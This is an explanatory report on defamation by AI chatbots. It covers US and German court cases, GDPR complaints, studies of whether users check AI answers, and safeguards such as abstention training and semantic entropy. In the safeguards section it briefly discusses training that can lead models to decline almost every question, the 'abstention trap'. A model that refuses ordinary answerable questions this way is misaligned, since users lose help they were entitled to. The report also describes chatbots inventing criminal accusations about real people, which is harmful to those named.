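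Volokh disagrees in one of the posts on Reason's list, arguing that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk that it is wrong. A newspaper that prints a rumour about a murder can still ruin the person it names, even if it labels the story a rumour. He also quotes a warning in OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation that hallucinations may become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. On that reasoning, a general disclaimer becomes less effective as a product improves. The claimants add that the accusations appear in an authoritative format, such as a biography or a direct answer, sometimes with invented sources, as Benesch describes.

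Walters remains the best authority for the companies, but the Georgia court relied on warnings that one reader had seen and on his experience of ChatGPT's errors. Neither Adams nor Durkin would assume the same of Google's readers. Adams did not know what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were or who had seen them, and Durkin treated whether a disclaimer appeared at all as a disputed fact. AI Overviews may be harder for the companies to defend than ChatGPT, because people can encounter one without choosing to use a chatbot. Experiments on how readers respond to warnings would be relevant evidence.

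Warnings also affect fault, because a company that warns users that its chatbot makes errors is less likely to look reckless about errors in general. But a warning does little to excuse the company once someone has pointed out a specific false statement. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

### Notice followed by repetition

Public figures have difficulty proving actual malice in these suits because when a chatbot first makes a false accusation, nobody at the company has read it or knows it is false. In his law review article *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*, Volokh suggested that if the victim tells the company about a specific false statement and the company lets its product go on making it, the later statements could meet the actual malice standard, because the company then knows the statement is false. A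 company could avoid liability by blocking the statement once it had been told.

The theory fits libel law fairly well, but two practical problems remain. The first is whose knowledge counts. In Delaware the claimant must eventually prove the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the publication, and a lawyer who opens a letter does not control a model. Adams noted that little case law applies this requirement to AI. She would not rule out that people in the legal department are among those responsible, especially since running such a product is a team effort.

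The other problem is deciding what counts as repeating a false claim. A newspaper can take down an article, but a chatbot writes each answer anew and may replace one invention with another. Suppose a man tells a company that its chatbot falsely accuses him of assault, and the chatbot then falsely accuses him of a shooting. The company knew that its product was unreliable about him, but it did not know about the shooting claim. It is much harder to decide whether the company was reckless in this case than if the chatbot had repeated the assault claim.

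Keene's allegation matches Volokh's theory most closely, because the life sentence allegedly appeared in May 2025 and again in June 2026. His first complaints could not have covered the later "kingpin" statements, which were new. Starbuck's 22 outputs include both repetitions and new accusations, so how many he can use may depend on what his letters said.

Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams did not require this in a complaint, but the issue will probably return. If no precise correction was possible, Google had only cruder options, such as refusing to answer questions about Starbuck. A jury would have more reason to excuse a company that tried a narrow correction and failed than one that did nothing, as Starbuck alleges Google did.

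### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents people from suing a social network over a user's post. A website does not count as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information".

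In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion recorded six days after the Starbuck ruling, Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer explain why they think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The statute's wording supports them, because no other person wrote that Walters had embezzled money, so it is difficult to name "another" provider of that information. Stanciuc reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) that a Munich court reached a comparable conclusion under German law that year, holding that AI Overviews are Google's own words.

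A company could reply that its model only rearranges other people's text in response to a question the user chose. American courts have sometimes protected automated tools on similar grounds. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), one of the Section 230 decisions cited in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), a federal court in California treated a tool that suggested advertising keywords as neutral and dismissed the claim. But suggesting a keyword is very different from writing a sentence that accuses someone of a crime.

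The strength of the defence probably depends on how the falsehood arose. It is weakest when the chatbot invented the claim entirely. In Battle's case, every fact came from a real source, but Bing supplied the false connection between them. If Google's AI had merely quoted the SEC's press release about Grybniak, Google would have a good argument for immunity, but the AI allegedly added a reference to a court ruling on fraud. The defence would be strongest if a chatbot copied somebody else's libel word for word, though the closer the copy, the more exposed the company would be to a copyright claim.

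The courts have not tested these arguments in the leading cases. Google did not include Section 230 among its three grounds in Delaware, and the court did not rely on it in ruling against Walters.

### Negligent design and private claimants

Private claimants may need to prove only negligence, so they can argue about how the company built the product without having to find someone who knew about the statement. Volokh proposes that those who have suffered a real loss could point to precautions the company failed to take, such as checking that a newspaper quotation exists before displaying it. That check would have caught the invented *Washington Post* article about Turley.

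The Georgia court's reasoning limits this argument but does not rule it out. Walters lost on negligence because he attacked the decision to release ChatGPT at all. A claimant would have a different case if they identified a particular precaution and showed that it was affordable and would have prevented the statement. One possible precaution is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. The company would respond that this also suppresses correct answers, and a jury would have to weigh that loss against the false statements prevented.

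The court in Walters compared OpenAI with its own industry. Goldman observes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, so it would nearly always meet it, while smaller competitors might not. He also warns that arguing about industry practice is expensive, since each side needs experts on what the industry is and whether newer safeguards should count. That favours claimants with large losses. Someone who loses one job offer because of a chatbot's answer may have a sound claim that costs more to prove than it is worth.

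Wolf River could be the first real test of a negligence claim. If the Minnesota court treats the company as a private claimant, the company can argue negligence and cite its cancelled contracts as the loss. The precaution is also easier to describe when an Overview cites its sources, because Google could have checked the sentence about the attorney general against the pages cited beneath it.

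## Defamation rulings and complaints outside the United States

No American court has yet held a company liable for defamation by a chatbot, but German courts have ordered two AI companies to stop repeating false statements. In the more detailed of the two decisions, the Munich Regional Court I ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 because its AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The judgment, LG München I (2026), compares Google's answers with the pages they cited, so readers can see how the error arose.

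### A scam that belonged to other companies

The two claimants are a publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026, when someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, frequent changes of name and demands for money from customers who had already paid, and included advice for readers on what to do. Six days later, another search produced a similar answer, with the added claim that the business billed people for services such as company listings by citing phone calls that never took place.

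Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning about someone else as their first source. The warning did not mention the publishers, and no other linked page connected them with the companies the Overviews named. Google's system had apparently merged several businesses into one, much as Bing merged the two men named Battle.

The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to machine learning, so it is unclear whether anyone there corrected this particular error.

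### Why the summary counted as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who violates someone's rights, and an indirect one, who only contributes to the violation. A claimant can seek an injunction against either without proving fault. But under a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine that merely links to an unlawful page has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule covered its Overviews.

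The Munich judges disagreed, partly because Google's system had answered the question in its own words and arranged the answer under headings that appeared in none of the sources. They gave more weight to the fact that the Overviews made claims that no source contained. They held Google responsible for these claims because the company had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

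The Federal Court had reasoned that search engines should be protected because a search company cannot investigate pages written by strangers, and because the internet would be unusable without search. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to an Overview, because Google can compare its own summary with the pages underneath without contacting their authors, and people can find those pages through ordinary links. The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that host other people's content, but the judges held that Google had gone beyond hosting.

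They also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the cited websites, which had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for an invented claim that takes some research to disprove.

The judgment does not settle whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains. The judges were willing to consider a duty that begins with a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. They refused, however, to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an Overview is. That seems right, because a company would have to investigate every plausible complaint, including doubtful ones.

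Starbuck needs his letters to Google as evidence of what its staff knew. The complaints did not serve that purpose, because the Munich court did not have to examine anyone's state of mind. But the publishers obtained only an order about future statements, not compensation.

### Links and warnings

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check an Overview by following its links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, whose front pages must not mislead people who read only the headline. The judges reasoned that an Overview, like a headline, is complete in itself and gives readers no reason to look further. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check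 every link.

This differs from Walters's case, where the Georgia court relied on warnings that a particular reader had seen. But the Munich judges also noted that the Overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so a clear warning could have changed part of their reasoning. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that Overviews now end with a note in small grey type that AI responses may include mistakes. The firm doubts that this is enough and suggests a prominent warning at the top. Even that might fail, since the rule about front pages does not depend on whether the newspaper admits that it makes errors.

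### What Google had to prove

The judges classified the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. They prohibited it anyway because it relied on the invented link to other companies. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, since the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

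German law requires a party that makes a damaging factual claim about someone to prove it. Google submitted negative customer reviews of the publishers, including complaints about subscriptions that customers had paid for but not received. The judges found that anonymous reviews did not establish the facts, and prohibited the claims about unanswered letters and locked digital content. They treated those claims as untrue because Google had not proved them, which is weaker than finding them false. The publishers had, however, supplied a sworn statement that they had no link to the other companies.

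A search company that compared an Overview with its sources would catch the invented link, but not a damaging claim that the system had taken from an unreliable review. TCI Law warns that the safest legal course would be for AI systems to say nothing negative about anyone, which would make them useless to a person asking whether an email is a fraud. This objection has some force against the part of the ruling on reviews, but much less against the part on invented connections.

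The publishers lost on two points. The judges did not consider it damaging to say that the publishers worked with a debt collection company, so they had to disprove that claim and had not done so. The other disputed statement appeared in neither Overview, and the judges would not prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw themselves.

### The order and the planned appeal

The court prohibited Google from repeating the remaining claims, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order also applies outside Germany. Google had argued that the order was unnecessary because the original texts no longer appeared. The judges replied that Google had made no binding promise and that the algorithms might produce the same claims again.

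The order is an interim injunction, so the court has not finally decided the dispute. Unless Google accepts the result, it would have to be reviewed in full proceedings. A Google spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that the company planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google had one month to appeal, but TCI Law, commenting later, did not know whether it had.

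### Other German decisions

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno, a teaching assistant in private law, argues that German courts are converging on liability for AI output. However, the decisions concern quite different wrongs.

| Court and date | AI product | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | AI Overview about an operation | Competition law | Application failed |
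| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok's account on X | An association's right to its reputation | Interim injunction |
| Hamm, May 2026 | A clinic's chatbot | Unfair competition law | Clinic liable, not final |
| Munich, May 2026 | AI Overviews about two publishers | A company's right to its reputation | Interim injunction on most claims |
| Berlin, June 2026 | AI Overviews about perfumes | Trademark and unfair competition law | Application failed |

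The Hamburg case is the most similar to the Munich case. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group that heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes as privately funded. The order, LG Hamburg (2025), held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The judges did not think users would discount the reply because an AI had written it. They thought users would be encouraged to believe it because Grok described its answers as based on facts.

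The order has limits as a precedent. xAI had the chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true, and the judges decided without a hearing. Publication was also easy to prove because, unlike most chatbot answers, the reply was a public post, and it was still online when the judges ruled.

In Frankfurt, a group of doctors objected to an AI Overview's description of penis enlargement surgery. The Overview made no allegations about anyone, but the doctors argued that Google was abusing its dominant position by giving patients false information and drawing them away from medical websites. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court thought a false Overview could in principle break competition law, but that this error was not serious enough in context. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* quotes the court's view that the summary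 was "ultimately not false". The judges did not decide whether an Overview is Google's own statement, which was the central question in Munich.

The Hamm case concerned a clinic's chatbot that overstated its doctors' qualifications. A consumer association sued on behalf of the people the chatbot might mislead. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could produce the first national ruling on responsibility for a chatbot's statements, though not on defamation.

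Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour. A perfume company had objected to Overviews that named its brands and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. The judges held that users would see the text as a search aid, not as Google's own advertising. Grünecker prefers this approach and asks why summarising sources in ordinary language should make a search company the author. But *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm SKW Schwarz, notes that every statement in the Berlin Overviews linked to a matching search result. The Munich Overviews contained accusations with no source. A higher court could therefore uphold both decisions.

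### The duty to keep personal data accurate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another route, but only to individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. People can demand a correction and complain to a regulator if they do not get one.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Norway also applies the GDPR, and in March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority on his behalf. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false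 output and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

Holmen would have had trouble suing for libel in the United States, because he was the only person known to have read the answer. The GDPR's accuracy rule does not require another reader, a financial loss or proof of anyone's state of mind. It therefore suits private people, who often discover a false accusation by asking about themselves.

The error is hard to correct because there is no record of Holmen in a language model that an employee could find and change, as there would be in an ordinary database. The model's weights may contain only tendencies that combine into a sentence about a murder in his family when a user enters his name. OpenAI could block the name, but that would also suppress true information. It could train the model further on the name, but that may not change the answer to every version of the question. It could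 also have the chatbot search the web before answering.

OpenAI replied publicly that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since added web search, which improves accuracy. With search, ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb objected that the false association might remain in the model. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, and they may not need to, because the remaining harm to Holmen is small if no user can obtain the accusation. However, a user who switches search off may still obtain it.

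The dispute is also about which regulator is responsible. OpenAI serves European users through an Irish subsidiary, and the Austrian authority had passed an earlier noyb complaint, about a wrong date of birth, to its Irish counterpart. noyb argued that Norway's regulator could decide Holmen's case because OpenAI makes its product decisions in the United States.

### Hood and the cases that never reach a court

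Brian Hood, an Australian whistleblower, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT described him as one of those guilty of the wrongdoing he had exposed. His lawyers wrote to the company in March 2023, giving it 28 days to correct the error, but he dropped the plan in 2024 without filing suit. By late 2024, ChatGPT broke off its answers when it reached his name, as it did with Turley's. A register of judgments would not include this dispute, although the accusation was false and serious.

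Harm can also occur without a lawsuit. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised to him. The cancellation is better evidence that someone believed an Overview than anything in the Munich judgment, because the publishers in that case did not have to prove that they had lost a customer. Such evidence could decide a case in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation.

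Court records are most useful for reconstructing a particular error and what the company did about it. The Munich judgment, for example, shows that much the same accusation was still appearing eight days after the complaint. But court records are a poor guide to how often chatbots accuse people falsely. Suppose users ask 100 million questions about named people in a year. If one answer in a million contains a false accusation and one in ten of those answers leads to a suit, there are 100 false accusations and ten lawsuits. If one answer in a thousand contains a false accusation and one in 10,000 of those leads to a suit, there are 100,000 false accusations and still only ten lawsuits.

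## Whether people believe chatbots and whether they check

Google defended itself in Munich partly by arguing that users can check its Overviews. Surveys and experiments give some idea of how often people do. Philosophers have asked what would justify believing a chatbot.

### Ways of judging a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus asks when a reader should believe a chatbot's statement without confirming it elsewhere. He does not require certainty, since he believes an online shop that lists a product as out of stock even though he knows the site could be wrong. He describes five ways people judge what they read online and argues that none of them works for chatbots.

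People tend to believe established authorities. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people write about the world but no model of the world itself. He imagines a program that learned chess from everything people have written about it. The program might play well for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus first submitted his paper in 2023. His argument is weaker for a chatbot that searches the web, since its answer may rest on a page that does have authority, but the reader still has to check whether the answer matches the page.

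The way people talk is normally some evidence of their expertise, because people who learn to talk like physicists usually learn some physics. But a language model can use the same vocabulary whether or not what it says is right.

A reader can also check whether an answer is plausible, but Magnus thinks this only helps to reject answers. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. ChatGPT replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously wrong because Popper's and Lewis's names aren't in the label. A plausible answer is harder to judge, because it may be a guess that the chatbot presents as fact.

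Readers can also test a source on what they already know and, if it does well, believe it about the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though not in the statistical sense. ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument related to the thesis quite accurately and still get the thesis itself wrong. The tests of invented references support him. GPT-4o invented far fewer references on depression than on less studied disorders, so a reader who tested it on a familiar subject would probably expect too much of it on an obscure one.

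Finally, a reader can consult several sources and believe what they agree on. In one test, all 13 models repeated real references more consistently than invented ones, so Magnus goes too far in thinking that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little. But two chatbots can agree on a false statement, as ChatGPT and Bing did about Turley.

### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in a 2024 paper, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may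 happen to say something true.

People can sensibly rely on a source that has no interest in the truth, as they do on a thermometer. An article in The Conversation distinguishes this kind of reliance from trust. You may feel betrayed if a friend who promised to water your tulips lets them die, but you can only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails. On one theory of testimony, a person who tells you something also takes responsibility for its truth, which a chatbot cannot do. The article concludes that relying on ChatGPT may sometimes be justified but trusting it is not. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and suggests that trusting a bot's output may sometimes be more rational than trusting a human's.

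Comparing chatbots with instruments helps only if users know how reliable the instrument is. Magnus argues that a single error rate for chatbots would be meaningless, and the tests for invented references support his view, since their results vary widely. This is a reason not to rely on chatbots in general, but users may still be able to rely on a particular chatbot for a task on which someone has tested it.

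Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI is an unsafe source, so people cannot gain knowledge by trusting it. Epistemologists usually call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. A correct answer from a chatbot can fail this test if the same question could just as easily have produced a wrong one. The objection is strong when someone asks a chatbot for a private person's birthday, but much weaker when they ask for Einstein's.

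### What people say they do

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, 29% of all respondents, including those who did not know the products, said they trusted ChatGPT, and 18% said they trusted Google's Gemini. In the previous week, 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to a search, and 50% of those people trusted such answers.

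The institute's larger annual survey, described in Reuters Institute (2026), covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette reports that 20% of them trusted answers from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbots. The other survey's figure was 29%, but the two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the difference is not evidence that trust fell.

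Trust is much higher among people who use chatbots for news, 44% of whom trust the news they get this way, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Good experiences may have persuaded some of them, but people who distrust chatbots are also less likely to use them.

In the same survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, according to the survey report as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. That is consistent with the 4% reported by The Decoder, which is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not use chatbots for news, as the survey's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas explains in Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). About 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. The Decoder gave the 4% right after its figure for trust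 among active users, which makes it look as if hardly any of them click.

In the 2025 survey, 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Ross Arguedas warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they clicked often, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The institute suggests that people may click to read more about a subject rather than to check the answer, although clicking may also create trust when the source matches the answer.

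The institute considers its 2025 figures broadly in line with web-tracking data, which record behaviour directly. But tracking data usually count searches, while a survey counts people, and an experiment with 303 Americans shows that the two counts can give very different impressions.

### How often people checked in an experiment

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded what people did with citations. In March 2024, each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either pages a Google search found for that answer or random pages from other people's questions. They appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over one to see its web address.

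Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42%) looked at an address at least once, but participants looked at addresses for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%). On average, those 83 checked two or three of their ten answers. Many of them could truthfully say in a survey that they check sources, even though they left most answers unchecked. These figures also overstate real checking, because looking at an address can reveal that a website is irrelevant but not that the answer miscites it.

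People who checked gave lower ratings. Doubt may have led them to check, but the study cannot rule out that checking created the doubt.

### What citations do to belief

Answers without citations averaged a rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and that making the citations random took away 0.27. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations, and the published analysis does not show that this differs from zero. The abstract's claim that even random citations increased trust is therefore weakly supported.

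The loss of 0.27 is also hard to explain. In nine answers out of ten, nobody checked the address, so a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. The answers people did check would have had to lose nearly three points to lower the average by that much. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. The participants who got random citations may have been less generous with their ratings. The analysis also treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so it overstates how certain the results are.

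A larger experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), provides better evidence. In spring 2024, the researchers randomly divided 4,927 American adults into six groups. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. The groups saw the same text presented in different ways. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

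| Change to the presentation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Adding reference links | +0.09 |
| Replacing one good link with a broken or irrelevant one | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Highlighting doubtful statements, in some answers alongside well-supported ones | −0.16 |
| Adding an explanation of the system, with its pros and cons | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Showing that few other users found such answers helpful, instead of many | −0.21 |

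Links raised ratings only slightly, by less than a tenth of the typical variation. The gain was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. More worryingly, a bad link in an answer barely lowered its rating, even though the researchers had warned participants at the start that they might see fictitious information. However, the researchers replaced only one link in an answer, so the experiment does not show how people would react if every link were bad.

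Participants paid some attention to the links, spending about six seconds longer on each answer with links and making about one extra click for every three answers. They were most attentive to the first answer, but a bad link in that answer did not measurably lower their trust in it or in later ones.

If a citation leads people to believe an answer without opening the source, it helps them only if it is correct. Suppose that one answer in ten cites a page that does not support it, and that readers check one answer in ten regardless of quality. Of 1,000 answers, 100 have a bad citation, and readers check ten of those. The other 90 look more credible than they would without a citation. Doubling the checking would leave 80 undetected, while halving the rate of bad citations would leave 45. With so little checking, readers depend mostly on the company to get the citations right, and sourcing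 problems were common in the European broadcasters' test.

### Confident wording and warnings

Some experimental evidence supports Magnus's doubts about judging a chatbot by its style. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, and most participants could not have answered the specialist ones themselves.

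The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models tested, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

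In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and confidence. Their estimates of how likely an answer was to be right were lowest when the explanation included "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Wording that expresses doubt can mislead. When asked about two carts that stick together after a collision, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers instructed it to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. Hedging helps readers only if it appears when the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and found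 that people's estimates became more accurate. But they selected these ratings after the experiment, and the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

Highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment worked as a warning about particular statements. Orange marked statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online, and green marked statements with valid references. Some answers had both colours and others only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If the two versions were about equally common, the results imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and that the two colours together had almost no effect. Li and Aral, however, report that both versions lowered trust. They also state in their abstract that highlighting lowers trust even when the model's confidence is high, but they did not test this,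 because no group saw only green.

The explanation of the system was closer to the general warnings that AI companies cite in defamation suits. It listed misrepresented facts and bias among the system's limitations, but on average it had no effect on trust, and people without a college degree became more willing to share the answers. But most of the text was reassuring, including a claim that the system significantly reduces hallucination, so the result does not show what a short, plain disclaimer would do.

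### Whether users become warier

Some users do learn from errors. Fred Riehl, for example, had seen ChatGPT invent things before he checked its accusation against Mark Walters. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, many people wrote that they treat an AI answer as a starting point and confirm it elsewhere, especially on health or politics. These were written comments, so they do not show how common the habit is.

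The experiments found less caution. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants who had looked at a random citation trusted later answers no less, perhaps because they did not recognise the citation as an error. In Li and Aral's experiment, frequent users of generative AI trusted the answers more than other participants did. As with the news survey, this may be because people who distrust the technology avoid it, but the result does not suggest that experience makes most users warier.

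People say in surveys that they check political answers more often, but Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions. Participants also rated answers to political questions about 0.3 points higher than others. The researchers suspect that people worded political questions to fit their existing views. However, the participants had nothing at stake, and might have been more careful before voting or taking a medicine.

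Li and Aral's results on health are more consistent with caution. Links did not significantly raise trust in answers about vaccines and healthcare, and highlighting significantly lowered it. But links also had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control and immigration, and the experiment did not vary how much depended on an answer. Caution about health matters a good deal because health searches often return an AI answer. Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024, and 51% of the health searches, not counting those about Covid, returned an AI Overview.

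## Safeguards built into models and products

Because users check few of the answers they read, much depends on the safeguards developers build in. Developers can change how they train a model, give it documents to work from, or add a program that checks or blocks its output. Most published tests of these safeguards are about invented facts and references.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can train a model by rewarding it for answering "I don't know" when it would otherwise probably be wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes the usual way to judge the result. Before the training, researchers ask the model a set of questions and label the ones it gets right as "known" and the rest as "unknown". After the training, the model should still answer the known questions correctly and decline the unknown ones. The labels are rough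 because questions the model guesses correctly are also labelled "known".

Rewarding a model for declining to answer sets a threshold for answering, as penalising wrong answers does. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" r, answering gives a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than r. For example, a model might face 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of 40, a 50% chance on each of another 30 and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 30.

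| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 19 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 4 | 60 |

Raising the reward for declining to answer from 0 to 0.3 prevents 27 wrong answers and loses three right ones. Raising it to 0.6 prevents another 15 wrong answers but loses 15 right ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reward controls the trade-off in practice, across several models and sets of questions. The company therefore has to decide how many right answers to give up.

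The training may also teach a model to decline almost everything, because declining earns more reward than trying if the model gets most of its training questions wrong at first. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and proposes a training method that avoids it. On a set of real Google queries, the method reduced the hallucination rate by 38.6% for one small open model and 20.3% for another, compared with prompting alone. Accuracy rose slightly for both, so the models had not just stopped answering.

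### Comparing several answers

A product can also look for signs of guessing without retraining the model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

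The method has three steps. The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten. It then groups the answers by meaning, using a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group when the question is about the capital of France. Finally, it calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

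In the simpler version of the method, P(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers about sotorasib mean G12C, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If six mean G12C and four mean G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30. The product can decline to answer, or warn the user, when the entropy is above a chosen level.

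Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It scored a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for a version that counted every difference in wording as uncertainty, regardless of meaning. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which used different questions, the figure was about 60% for people who judged answers by reading the model's explanations.

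Long answers need an extra step because they make many claims at once. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but few detailed biographies online. The software split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. The result is relevant to defamation because models are most likely to guess about such people.

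The method's main weakness is that it measures consistency rather than accuracy. If the model gives the wrong answer, G12D, ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0, as it is for ten right answers. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method "won't catch" consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. A false accusation learned from the web could easily be one of them. The method can also raise false alarms, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers although both were right. Generating ten answers instead of one also costs more, so a company might use the method only for sensitive questions.

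### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

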